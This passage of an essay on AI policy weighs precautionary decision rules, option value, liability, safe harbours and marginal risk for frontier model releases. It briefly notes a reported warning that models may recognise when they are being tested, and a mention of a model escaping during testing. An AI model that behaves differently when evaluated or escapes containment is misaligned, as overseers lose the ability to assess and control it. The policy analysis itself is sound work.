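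Scientists usually take more care to avoid false positives, such as announcing that a substance causes cancer when it does not, but a regulator has reason to worry more about false negatives. If holding back a harmless model costs society $50 billion and releasing a dangerous one costs $1 trillion, twenty needless delays cost as much as one disaster. The regulator should therefore accept many false alarms, though not an unlimited number. Toxicologists build in a margin for error by dividing the dose that seems acceptable in animals, usually by 100, to set one for humans. An AI regulator could likewise require safeguards for a model that came close to a dangerous capability in tests, since users may later get more out of it than the testers did.

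Reversing the burden of proof also gives developers more reason to test their models. Under negligence law, a company may prefer not to run a test whose result could help a plaintiff. If it cannot release its model without evidence of safety, it has to run the test. Alessandra Arcuri made this argument about regulation in general in 2007. She would divide the burden, so that those who want to restrict an activity must first give some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, and its proponents must then supply information about it. This seems sensible for AI, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else does. But a company that needs a reassuring result has a reason to choose easy tests, so outside evaluators would also be needed.

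### Precaution in proposals for frontier AI

Aguirre and the supporters of "affirmative safety" would both shift the burden of proof to frontier AI developers. Aguirre's standard is stricter because he wants extensive guarantees of safety, while affirmative safety only requires developers to show that their risk is within a stated limit. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* would have developers keep adding precautions against extinction until the risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP).

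Ramakrishnan's 2026 position is milder. He wants the law to make developers investigate and reduce their risks in advance, and to let officials or independent firms check that they do. He does not ask developers to prove that every model is safe. The nonprofits that have sued five AI companies in San Francisco want the most drastic response, a court order to stop further development of the most advanced models.

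Developers also sometimes act before there is proof of danger. In 2025, some applied a weak knowledge condition by adding safeguards because they could not rule out a danger. Their response was moderate, since they still released the models. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how drastic the response should be and whether the company should choose it.

### One release judged by three rules

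Suppose a developer can release its model to everyone now, release it in stages, or delay release for a year to test it further. The model is either harmless or dangerous. If it is dangerous, the first users in a staged release notice the problem, and the developer cuts off access after $30 billion of damage. With a delay, the tests reveal the danger and the developer never releases the model. The payoffs are invented and show the net effect on society in billions of dollars.

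| Option | Model harmless | Model dangerous | Expected value if the chance of danger is 1% | Worst outcome | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | +100 | −1,000 | +89 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged release | +80 | −30 | +78.9 | −30 | 30 |
| Delay a year | +50 | 0 | +49.5 | 0 | 50 |

Expected value works like expected harm but also counts the benefits. For releasing now, it is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 89. This is the highest of the three, so a developer that maximises expected value releases the model to everyone at once.

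Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome of delay is no gain or loss, which is better than losing $30 billion or $1 trillion, so a developer that follows maximin delays.

Under the minimax regret rule, a developer chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Regret is the gap between the result of the developer's choice and the best result it could have achieved had it known the truth about the model. If the developer delays a harmless model, society gets $50 billion instead of a possible $100 billion, a regret of $50 billion. If it releases the model in stages, the regret is $20 billion if the model is harmless and $30 billion if it is dangerous. Staged release has the smallest maximum regret, so the developer chooses it.

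The three rules differ because they use different information. The expected-value answer depends on the 1% chance of danger. If that chance were between about 2% and 50%, staged release would have the highest expected value. A developer that believed the chance was between 3% and 40% could therefore choose staged release without settling on a figure.

Under maximin, probability makes no difference. Even if the chance of danger were one in a million, the developer would delay, giving up about $50 billion to avoid an expected harm of $1 million. Minimax regret also leaves out probability, but it counts lost benefits. Its recommendation depends on the payoffs. If a dangerous model could do $60 billion of damage during a staged release, the developer would delay under this rule too.

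Economists and philosophers disagree about which of the last two rules better expresses precaution. Chisholm and Clarke (1993) preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits that a precaution sacrifices. Sven Ove Hansson (1997) defended maximin, arguing that precaution means avoiding the worst outcome. He imagined a dying lake that people might save by adding iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Under minimax regret, they add the chemical, because their greatest regret would be letting the lake die when they could have saved it. Under maximin, they leave the lake alone, because the chemical might fail and leave them with both a dead lake and poisoned animals. Maximin therefore does not always favour protective action.

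### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Few philosophers would use maximin for every decision. In a 2006 article, Stephen Gardiner adopted three conditions for using it from the political philosopher John Rawls. The decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the options they reject must have outcomes they could not accept. Gardiner added that the threat must be realistic.

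Sunstein's *‘We simply do not know’* (2024) quotes Gardiner's illustration. Option A gives you either $100 or a bullet, and option B gives you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You might choose A if you knew the chance of the bullet was one in ten million, but if you had no idea of the odds, you would be foolish to risk your life for an extra $50.

Releasing a frontier model plausibly meets the condition about probabilities. Whether it meets the condition about unacceptable outcomes depends on the catastrophe. Human extinction surely qualifies, but people could recover from a $1 trillion loss spread over the world, even though it would be terrible.

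The hardest condition to meet is that people care little about the gains. Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst cases from AI would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. Where people do care little about the gains, he thinks the principle is close to trivial, because anyone would pay $1 to remove a possible catastrophe.

Gardiner made a reasonable case that climate change meets the condition, since the cost of stabilising emissions is large but manageable compared with the possible damage. A supporter of delay could similarly argue that society already manages without next year's AI model and could do so for a few more months. This argument supports a short delay much more strongly than a permanent ban, because a delay would postpone most of the benefits that a ban would eliminate.

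Jonathan Aldred has suggested another way to meet the condition: hold that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. Gains above the guaranteed minimum then matter little, however large. But people accept small risks of their own death for ordinary gains, and a defender of this view would have to explain why a society may not do the same.

Gardiner defended his version partly by arguing that it matches people's intuitions about the central cases of precaution. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this, arguing that several precautionary practices from navigation together fit those intuitions better. If so, Gardiner's claim to have found the core of precaution is weaker, though his conditions could still be a good guide to when maximin is sensible.

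### Extra weight for the worst case

Someone who rejects maximin may still think that ordinary calculations give too little weight to catastrophes. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein 2006) recommends special precautions against worst cases for three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of a catastrophic loss. Politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits only in the distant future. And nobody can assign probabilities to some dangers.

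The first two reasons call for an adjustment only when an analyst has left out part of the expected loss, such as the social and psychological effects of a disaster. Analysts do leave such effects out. In the example, the regulator could correct for this by multiplying the losses from a dangerous model by some factor. Staged release becomes better than releasing now when the factor is slightly above 2, but delay becomes better than staged release only when it exceeds 99. The regulator can therefore give the worst case many times its original weight and still reject delay.

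Sunstein has remained wary of ignoring costs. In *Maximin* (2020), he called the maximin rule "a terrible idea for regulatory policy" in general because it would probably reduce people's well-being, though he found it attractive under certain conditions. One such condition is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, but conventional cost-benefit analysis may support eliminating those cases anyway.

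*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two attitudes that can lead people to focus on the worst case. With ambiguity aversion, people assume unfavourable probabilities because they cannot assign precise ones. With risk avoidance, they give bad outcomes extra weight even when they know the probabilities. If researchers established that a release had exactly a 1% chance of causing a disaster, a person who was only averse to ambiguity would have no further reason for special caution, but a risk-avoiding person would still have one.

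### People who never agreed to the risk

The table does not show who receives the payoffs. Perhaps the $100 billion goes mostly to the company and its customers, while everyone bears the risk. Some philosophers argue that people exposed to a risk of death without their consent have a complaint, and that benefits to others do not cancel it, however large the total.

Simon Caney argued along these lines about climate change in 2009. He holds that human rights are too fundamental to discount like other costs and benefits. Rich countries receive nearly all the benefits of continued emissions, while people in poor countries bear most of the danger. The rich could also cut their emissions without violating anyone's rights. In his view, when one policy has a plausible chance of violating rights and another would not violate them, a government must choose the second, even if the violation is unlikely.

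The comparison with AI is partly convincing. A developer can usually delay a release, and someone who has never used its model could die in an attack that the model made possible. But a model's benefits may spread more widely than those of burning fuel in a rich country, particularly if it helps find new medicines.

Everyday risks create a serious difficulty for the argument. Anyone who drives to a shop exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them. If every plausible risk of death violated a right, nobody could permissibly drive, even to deliver medicine. A release with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe that would kill 100,000 people at random out of 8 billion exposes each person to a 1 in 80 million chance of death, far less than most people's yearly risk from traffic.

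A defender of the argument can reply that driving is a mutual arrangement. Pedestrians also benefit from goods delivered by road, many of them drive, and voters can demand lower speed limits. People affected by an AI release may have had no comparable benefit and no say in it. This reply explains why the driver may go to the shop, but it also implies that a developer could answer much of the complaint by sharing the benefits and accepting public control.

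The strength of the complaint also depends on when it is assessed. Before the release, each person can complain only of a 1 in 80 million chance of death. After a catastrophe, 100,000 people are dead because the company gambled for the benefit of others, and their complaint is much stronger. Philosophers disagree about which of these moments should count. If the earlier one does, the rights-based argument adds little to a calculation of expected harm. The argument is powerful if the later one counts, but it then also implies that many ordinary activities are wrong because they are almost certain to kill somebody eventually.

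Catriona McKinnon's argument from justice avoids some of this difficulty by comparing two mistakes. A government might waste money on climate precautions that prove unnecessary, or it might take none and leave later generations on a planet where survival is very difficult. She argues that justice requires the government to risk wasting the money, even if nobody knows the odds. An AI regulator's choice may be less clear, because needlessly delaying a useful medical system could cause deaths as well as waste money.

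### What waiting is worth

A developer may have a good reason to wait even if it cares only about expected value. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when an option is irreversible and better information may come later, a decision-maker should attach extra value to keeping its choices open. For example, a government that leaves a rainforest standing can still fell it later, but once it does, it gives up every other use of the forest.

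Publishing a model's weights is irreversible in the same way. Suppose a developer can publish them now, or keep the model on its own servers for a year and then decide. As before, publishing is worth $100 billion to society if the model is harmless and costs $1 trillion if it is dangerous, and the chance of danger is 1%. This time, waiting costs only $5 billion, because customers can pay to use the model in the meantime without harm to others. Tests during the year will show whether it is safe to publish. In billions of dollars, the expected values are:

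publish now = 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89

never publish = 0

wait, then publish only if harmless = 0.99 × 95 = 94.05

A developer that compared only publishing now with never publishing would publish now. If it also considers waiting, it should wait, because waiting is worth about $5 billion more than publishing now. Waiting would remain worthwhile as long as the delay cost less than about $10.1 billion. The delay in the earlier table cost $50 billion, so it had the lowest expected value.

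The result depends on the tests being good enough at detecting a dangerous model. If they would detect one only 40% of the time, waiting would be worth $88.05 billion, slightly less than publishing at once. They would need to detect it about half the time for waiting to be worth more. Missed dangers are a real concern for AI, since Anthropic has warned that its models may be aware when it is testing them. A developer that asks for another year should be able to explain what it expects to find out and how.

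Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) turns this reasoning into an Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle, under which regulators who lack information about an irreversible harm should in effect buy an option to prevent it later. Releasing a model only through paid access preserves such an option, because the developer can still withdraw the model if it proves dangerous.

Waiting can also cause irreversible harm. Chisholm and Clarke note that greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for a century or more, go on accumulating while governments delay cutting emissions. Similarly, if a patient dies during a year of testing and the AI system would have saved them, that death can't be undone. Keeping options open is a reason to delay only where the harm from releasing a system is harder to reverse than the harm from waiting.

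### When precaution is dangerous too

Manson uses the term "catastrophe principle" for the rule that the mere possibility of catastrophe requires precaution. He objects that any precaution might itself lead to a catastrophe. Turner and Hartzell explain this objection by comparing it with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because unbelief might bring eternal punishment. For all anyone knows, God instead punishes people who believe only to protect themselves. Similarly, a regulator might cause a catastrophe by holding back a model that would have designed a vaccine against the next pandemic.

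Sunstein similarly objected that strong precautionary principles would paralyse governments by forbidding both regulation and the failure to regulate. The same problem can arise in the table if a less careful rival might release an equally dangerous model whatever the first developer does. The worst outcome of every option is then a loss of at least $1 trillion, and maximin may no longer favour delay.

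Alan Randall replies that Sunstein assumes any risk triggers the precautionary principle, and that the risks of acting and not acting are usually about equal. Most versions of the principle apply only to severe threats, and the risks on one side are often much greater. Steel would also apply the same version of the principle to the precaution itself. If that version recommends a measure, it must not also recommend against the measure because of the harm the measure might do.

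Steel's test is useful because it distinguishes between precautions. There is little reason to expect a three-month delay by one company to cause a catastrophe. A permanent worldwide ban could cost many lives if it prevented important medical discoveries, so its supporters have more to justify. A model that finds flaws in software is a harder case, because withholding it could leave hospitals and power grids exposed to attackers who already have a similar tool. A regulator might give defenders the model first instead of allowing full release or banning it.

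Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, recounts Martin Peterson's more formal objection that the principle becomes incoherent as a decision rule once someone states it precisely. Randall replies that Peterson assumes a complete list of outcomes and at least some knowledge of their relative likelihood. Ordinary risk management works well under those conditions, but people turn to precaution mainly when the conditions do not hold. Peterson's result still applies to anyone who wants one exact rule for every decision, but most supporters of precaution do not want one.

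### How much evidence should trigger a duty

Supporters of the principle require some threshold of evidence so that not every imaginable catastrophe triggers it. Gardiner counts only realistic threats. David Resnik would require scientific arguments that a threat is plausible, for example because it fits established theory or resembles something that has already happened. He warns against equating plausibility with probability, since people can find a threat plausible and still consider it extremely unlikely.

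Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis*, finds this unsatisfactory because a 0.01% risk of a nuclear accident might be acceptable even if a 0.001% risk of a new pathogen escaping from a laboratory is not. He argues that a regulator needs numbers to set the right threshold for each danger, and that once it has them it may as well carry out a full benefit-cost analysis.

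A threshold of evidence implies some view about probability, but a regulator can apply one without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. Capability thresholds already work this way. For example, a regulator could require stronger safeguards whenever novices using a model completed most of the steps towards a dangerous pathogen in a controlled test. Officials would need a rough view of the danger to choose that test, but not a separate forecast for every release.

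Requiring too much evidence is also dangerous. Turner and Hartzell point out that a stricter knowledge condition makes the precautionary principle harder to use in the uncertain cases it was meant for. If a regulator could act only after AI had helped to cause a massacre, the principle would do nothing to prevent the first one. A system's demonstrated ability to cause serious harm in a realistic test seems a better trigger than an imagined disaster or one that has already happened, although it will miss dangers that nobody knows how to test for.

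### The lives lost to delay

Phillips-Robins imagines a new heart drug that has passed its clinical trials and would probably save thousands of lives over ten years. Experts estimate a 0.001% chance that the trials missed a major long-term problem that would seriously harm millions of people. A regulator that followed maximin would reject the drug. Yet if five million people were at risk, the expected number harmed would be only 50.

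This is a strong argument against maximin but a weaker one against precautionary duties in general. Gardiner's conditions do not apply to the example, because the probability is known and most people care a good deal about the thousands of lives. Steel's version also requires proportionality. Among the precautions that his principle can consistently recommend, a regulator should choose the least costly. It might approve the drug, monitor patients and withdraw the drug at the first sign of trouble. An AI regulator could similarly prefer a staged release to a year's delay if the first users were likely to discover the danger in time.

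Proportionality works less well when the harm could happen all at once. A doctor can stop prescribing a drug after the first hundred patients fall ill, but closing a user's account does not help if that user has already released a pathogen. In such cases, the least burdensome precaution that would still work may be to withhold the model or some of its abilities.

The historical record gives some support to precaution. Steel examined cases in which critics claimed that regulators had been too cautious, and found that the regulators had often imposed no regulation at all. When they had, most measures were mild and fairly easy to reverse, such as the US warning label on products containing the sweetener saccharin. Delayed responses to real dangers had frequently caused serious and lasting harm. He concludes that regulators are biased towards waiting, because the firms that gain from an activity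 have more influence than the people who may suffer from it later.

The historical evidence is mixed. Gardiner used genetically modified crops as an example of a danger that justified maximin, and the philosopher Jon Elster used nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that both examples now look badly out of date. The cases Steel collected are mainly about pollution and health, where delayed regulation usually hurt people gradually. They are better evidence about how governments respond to early warnings than about how likely any particular warning about AI is to be right.

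### Benefit-cost analysis as the alternative

In his essay for the Institute for Law & AI, a research organisation, Phillips-Robins rejects the precautionary principle but thinks that the US government neglects catastrophic risks, which he defines as threats that could kill at least tens of millions of people. He wants federal agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of policies that affect such risks, and to justify those policies in words as well.

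He mainly argues that policymakers cannot avoid probabilities. A person standing at a crosswalk must either cross or stay, and the choice reflects some view of the danger. A government that declines to regulate a technology is likewise betting that the burdens of regulation would outweigh its benefits. He concludes that the idea of deep uncertainty is incoherent in practical policymaking, and that policymakers with poor estimates should improve them.

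The argument shows that officials must choose, but not that they have good grounds for any particular probability. Two officials could approve the same release even if one believed the risk was 1 in a million and the other believed it was 1 in 1,000. Someone could infer a range of probabilities from their decision, but the public would learn little about the model from that range.

His practical objection is more persuasive. A government worried about a pandemic has many possible precautions and a limited budget, and none of the precautions removes the danger completely. The precautionary principle amounts to "Do something!" without specifying how much to spend or on what. Steel's proportionality requirement helps the government choose between precautions that reach the same safety target, but somebody still has to set the target.

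Phillips-Robins warns officials against trusting the calculations blindly, because rare but extreme losses can produce strange results, and a tiny chance of an enormous harm can overwhelm everything else in the sum. A policy that rests on such a number should therefore also have a plausible argument that does not depend on it. This gives judgement a large role in the cases where people usually appeal to precaution, so his approach differs less in practice from a moderate precautionary principle than his rejection of that principle suggests.

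When the probabilities are unknown but the possible costs and benefits lie within a known range, an agency can sometimes use breakeven analysis. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein gives the example of a cybersecurity regulation that would cost $100 million and bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. The regulation is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. He accepts that this method fails if the possible losses range from nothing to human extinction and no one can say how likely any of them is.

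Phillips-Robins proposes adding his approach to Circular A-4, the White House's guidance to federal agencies on analysing regulations. Because that guidance covers only formal rulemaking, he also drafted principles that would discourage agencies from ignoring a risk merely because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. He also proposes a presidential order requiring agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks relevant to their work. All of these measures are directed at government, so an AI company would have to change its release decisions only if an agency used the analysis to write a binding rule that it had the legal authority to issue.

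## The case for lighter duties on developers

Strict liability, risk thresholds and precautionary duties all put a burden on the company that builds a general-purpose model. Some technologists, investors and policy researchers think most of this burden should fall elsewhere, mainly on the people who use a model harmfully. Others would accept supervision of developers but want to protect them from lawsuits.

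### Regulating applications instead of models

Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI and runs an AI investment fund, argued in Time in August 2024 that lawmakers should regulate applications of AI rather than the underlying technology. He was opposing SB 1047, a California bill that would have held developers of the largest models liable for catastrophic harm if they failed to take reasonable care. The governor vetoed it the next month. Ng wrote that an electric motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its maker cannot guarantee that nobody will build the bomb, so it makes more sense to regulate the blender than the motor. He supported action against specific abuses of AI, such as pornographic deepfakes and fake product reviews. He also warned that compliance costs would discourage companies from releasing open models, which he said academics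 need for safety research.

Ng likewise argued, in a post that Ramakrishnan cites, that companies should be liable for "specific implementations" built to serve customers, but not for the general models underneath. Anjney Midha, an investor at the venture capital firm a16z, similarly objected that SB 1047 regulated models instead of their malicious uses. Both men have a financial interest in the industry, but supporters of stricter duties still need to answer their argument.

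The comparison between a model and a motor works well when another business stands between the model and the victim. A hospital that uses a model to diagnose patients knows far more about those patients than the developer does, and a regulator can supervise the hospital. But when a terrorist asks a general chatbot for help with a pathogen, there is no such business, and regulators can act only on the terrorist or the developer. A bomb-maker can also easily swap one motor for another, whereas a model could supply expertise that the attacker lacks. And a developer that sells access to a model can watch for misuse and refuse to help, which a manufacturer cannot do once it has sold a motor.

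Malo Bourgon, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Canadian legislators that rules for separate sectors will fit general systems badly, because the same model could help discover drugs, hack computers and help someone develop dangerous compounds (openparliament.ca). Ramakrishnan says the view that developers should never be liable for misuse is indefensible as both law and policy. In *Untangling AI Liability*, Abraham and Sharkey would apply different liability rules to different applications and kinds of harm, but would not exempt general models as a class.

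Part of the disagreement is about how large the danger is. In a statement to the US Senate, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, Ng called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped". If he is right, rules for hospitals, banks and deepfake websites would deal with most of the harm, but they would not if a release has a 0.1% chance of contributing to mass death.

### Lawsuits as a way of governing AI

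Dean Ball, a policy researcher, thinks the danger could be serious but that lawsuits are a poor way to deal with it. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, published in February 2025, he describes how American judges and scholars expanded liability in the mid-twentieth century to make companies invest in safety. He thinks the result is closer to a casino, where a few plaintiffs win enormous sums and most injured people get nothing. He cites a school groundskeeper who developed cancer after being soaked in the weedkiller Roundup. A San Francisco jury awarded him $289 million even though the Environmental Protection Agency considered Roundup unlikely to cause cancer, and the courts eventually cut the award to $21 million. The verdict was less strange than Ball suggests, because the World Health Organization's cancer agency had classified Roundup's active ingredient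 as probably carcinogenic in 2015.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) applies the criticism to AI. Only about half the money that defendants pay in tort cases reaches the victims, and plaintiffs tend to sue whoever is richest. Manus, an AI agent sold by a Chinese start-up, ran partly on a model from Anthropic. If a business had hurt someone with Manus, Anthropic would have been the easiest target for a lawsuit, whatever its share of the blame. Judges and juries with no particular expertise would set the first standards for frontier AI, and the order in which accidents happened would determine which standards came first. Ball fears that a single bad ruling could set American companies back months in their competition with China.

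He also compares AI with railways, electricity and telephone networks. An electricity company may have to pay if its badly maintained power line starts a fire, but nobody can sue it when a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity, so almost any misuse of it is foreseeable in some sense. If foreseeability were enough for liability, a developer could have to pay for a large share of all human wrongdoing.

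This is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, which few people propose. It is a weaker argument for lighter duties overall, because Ball acknowledges that many of these protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in the country. His history also mostly concerns strict liability for products, and he suggests that negligence might be a better choice. He also would not protect a developer whose model escapes during testing and harms strangers, so ordinary lawsuits would still apply to OpenAI's break-in of July 2026.

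### What happened to vaccine makers

Ball's most useful evidence that liability can drive out good products comes from vaccines. According to the US Supreme Court in *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), manufacturers of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough faced nine product-liability suits between 1978 and 1981, but more than 200 a year by the mid-1980s. Two of the three American manufacturers withdrew, and the third estimated that its potential liability was 200 times its annual sales of the vaccine.

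Congress responded in 1986 with a law that sends most claims to a federal compensation programme. An injured person does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, and a tax on each dose pays for the awards. Ball cites an estimate that 85% of the programme's spending on claims reaches victims. According to research that Ramakrishnan quotes, a recovery followed in which several new vaccines were approved and prices partly stabilised.

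An AI developer receives only part of the benefit from a model that answers medical questions well, just as a vaccine manufacturer earns nothing from the protection a vaccinated child gives other children. The threat of large damages could therefore make either company withdraw a product that does far more good than harm.

In other respects the comparison is weak. Vaccine makers left a business whose sales were tiny compared with their potential liability, whereas AI companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on new models even though negligence law already applies to them. Regulators had also approved the vaccines before they were sold. When Congress protected the manufacturers, it provided compensation for injured families, and a small tax per dose could pay for it because the injuries were scattered among individual children. A tax like that would not work for a $200 billion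 disaster. The vaccine case is a reason to be careful about suits over medical advice, but it gives little reason to limit liability for helping someone make a pathogen.

### Safe harbours

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some or all liability if it meets a specified standard. In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests several versions. In one, a central regulator's approval would bring immunity or a firm limit on damages. Alternatively, companies or a standards body could write best practices, and a developer that followed them would be protected. A start-up with a better idea could ignore them and rely on its insurance.

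His *Framework* develops a third version in more detail. A government commission would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers against them once a year. Joining would be voluntary. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. To discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body, the commission could revoke that body's licence, which would immediately end the immunity of every company it had certified. This might work as a deterrent, but a commission could hesitate to penalise a body that had certified half the industry.

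Negligence law gives companies a reason to avoid testing their models, because the records could be used against them. A safe harbour for certified companies could weaken that reason, since they would have less to fear from their records and auditors could insist on the tests anyway.

The disadvantage is that a company has no legal reason to do better than the standard. If the standard required only the advanced safety regime in Ramakrishnan's example, a certified developer could stop there and keep its immunity, whereas under negligence law it would be in breach for not adopting the comprehensive one. Standards for frontier AI are likely to fall behind because the models change quickly.

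Ball would allow lawmakers to limit the immunity, for example to incidents that cause less than $500 million in property damage. Above that figure, a court could presume that the developer had taken reasonable care but let the victims prove otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection entirely. The proposal would then mainly shield developers from ordinary claims, and victims of a catastrophe could still sue. Without a limit, those victims would have no claim against a certified developer that had been negligent but not grossly negligent, and the criminal who misused the model could hardly compensate them.

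In the comments on Ball's essay on Hyperdimensional, one reader objected to letting the industry write its own best practices. A developer can already tell a jury that it followed industry standards, but the jury can decide that the standards were too low. The reader saw no reason to give that decision to companies with a financial interest in low standards.

Ball would prefer to have AI systems negotiate contracts between developers and business customers that set out who pays for which harms. Readers pointed out that a bystander has no contract with the developer. Ball replied that contracts can include compensation for third parties, but he accepts that they would not deal with harms such as an accidental pandemic. He also thinks that liability alone gives companies only a weak incentive to prevent such disasters, because managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses. If he is right,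 there is a case for fewer lawsuits but also for stricter supervision before harm occurs.

### What withholding one model achieves

A developer might accept that its model is dangerous and still argue that the marginal risk of releasing it is small, because similar models exist or soon will. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave this argument some support in April 2026. In remarks that Ramakrishnan quotes, he said that other companies would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model, and that open models from China would do so within a year and a half.

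Suppose existing models create a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster each year, and a new release would raise that chance to 1.1%. The expected harm after the release would be $11 billion a year, but $10 billion of that would remain if the developer withheld its model. It seems fair to hold the developer responsible only for the extra 0.1 percentage points, or $1 billion a year.

Suppose ten developers each release a model that adds 0.1 percentage points to the risk. Together they raise it from 1% to 2%, adding $10 billion a year in expected harm. All of that harm is counted if each developer weighs its own $1 billion against the benefits of its model, but not if each dismisses its share as a slight change to an existing risk.

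The calculation fails in a different way if the models are substitutes. Suppose any one of the ten would give the same terrorists all the help they need, raising the risk from 1% to 2%, and the other nine would add nothing. Withholding one model then makes no difference as long as the others are released, so each developer correctly calculates a marginal risk of zero. Yet together the ten developers have added one percentage point. Only an agreement or a law covering all of them could prevent that increase. A marginal risk of zero can therefore justify one company's release, but it doesn't justify a government's decision to leave the whole industry alone.

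The argument is weaker when a comparable model is expected but not yet available. If a rival is six months behind, delaying release until it catches up avoids half a year of the added risk, worth about $500 million in the example. Defenders can also use the delay to repair their systems. Anthropic released one powerful model to organisations that run critical infrastructure before offering it more widely, to give them time to do this.

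A developer also has to compare its release with what people can actually do with rival models. If rivals sell access to their models with effective safeguards, publishing the weights of an equally capable model adds a good deal of risk, because users can remove its safeguards.

### Company policies that depend on rivals

Some developers have written this reasoning into their safety policies. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

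In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, because if a careful company pauses, a less careful one may take the lead.

Both policies make one company's caution depend on another's. OpenAI's conditions prevent it from becoming the least careful developer, but still let that developer influence how much protection everyone else provides. OpenAI itself judges whether lower safeguards would add much risk. Under Anthropic's revised policy, the duty to pause is weakest when no company has a clear lead. If two leading companies followed such a rule and neither was clearly ahead, neither would have to pause, even if both thought their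 safeguards were inadequate.

### When a whole industry is careless

A developer that followed its rivals might tell a jury that it did what everyone else did. Learned Hand rejected that defence fifteen years before he wrote his formula. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug owners did not supply receivers, but Hand held the tugs' owner responsible because an adequate receiver was reliable and cheap compared with what it could save. He wrote that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt a new device, and that courts must ultimately decide what precautions are required.

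*The T.J. Hooper* applies most easily to AI safeguards that, like the radios in that case, are cheap and known to work. If a filter for dangerous biology questions met that description, a developer could not excuse itself by showing that its competitors had left it out. A year's delay is much more expensive, and nobody can be sure what it would achieve. The case lets a jury look past industry custom, but the plaintiff must still show that the precaution was worth its cost.

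Custom can also help plaintiffs. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that voluntary AI standards already have legal force because American courts can use them to decide what is reasonable. Their example is the AI Risk Management Framework, published by the US standards agency NIST. No law punishes a developer merely for ignoring it, but a victim's lawyer could ask why the company skipped a precaution it recommends. "Legal force" is a little strong, since a jury may disregard a voluntary standard, but companies still cannot treat their standards as mere promises.

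Kierans and colleagues also think that keeping thorough safety records would reduce a careful developer's liability. They rely on research in which judges, lawyers and insurers in the nuclear industry confirmed that good documentation can do this. Ramakrishnan is less optimistic because the same records can show that a company knew about a danger. Both effects are plausible, and which is larger probably depends on whether the company acted on what it found.

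### Causation when another model would have served

The existence of similar models may help a developer more on causation than on breach. Under the usual but-for test, a plaintiff must show that the injury would not have happened without the defendant's carelessness. If a criminal used one model to attack a power grid but could have used any of nine others, the developer can argue that the attack would have happened anyway.

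Courts relax the but-for test when several causes operate together and each would have been enough to cause the harm. In *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), sparks from a locomotive started a fire that merged with a fire of unknown origin and destroyed the plaintiff's property. Either fire alone would have destroyed it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin made the railway pay for the whole loss, since otherwise two wrongdoers could each escape liability by blaming the other. The same reasoning would apply if an attacker used two models and either would have been enough.

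The attacker who used only one model is a harder case. The rule in *Kingston* does not directly cover it, because the other nine models resemble fires that never started. A developer would still need evidence that the attacker would have turned to a rival's model and that the rival's safeguards would not have stopped him. If all ten developers had been equally careless, a judge might also be reluctant to accept a defence that would excuse them all.

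Victims may also be unable to show which model the criminal used. Courts have sometimes relaxed the rules of proof when those rules would have defeated a whole group of deserving plaintiffs. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women harmed by a drug their mothers took during pregnancy, and they could not identify the manufacturer. The California Supreme Court let them recover from the manufacturers according to their shares of the market. This solution would suit AI models less well than it suited the drug, because many companies made the drug to the same formula, while AI models differ in their abilities and safeguards.

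Ramakrishnan also cites *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962) as an example of judges being lenient about causation when a defendant was clearly careless. A ship's captain made no attempt to rescue a sailor who had gone overboard, possibly more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but the court awarded full damages. A court might be similarly unsympathetic to a developer that ignored clear warnings and then argued that a rival's model would have done the same damage.

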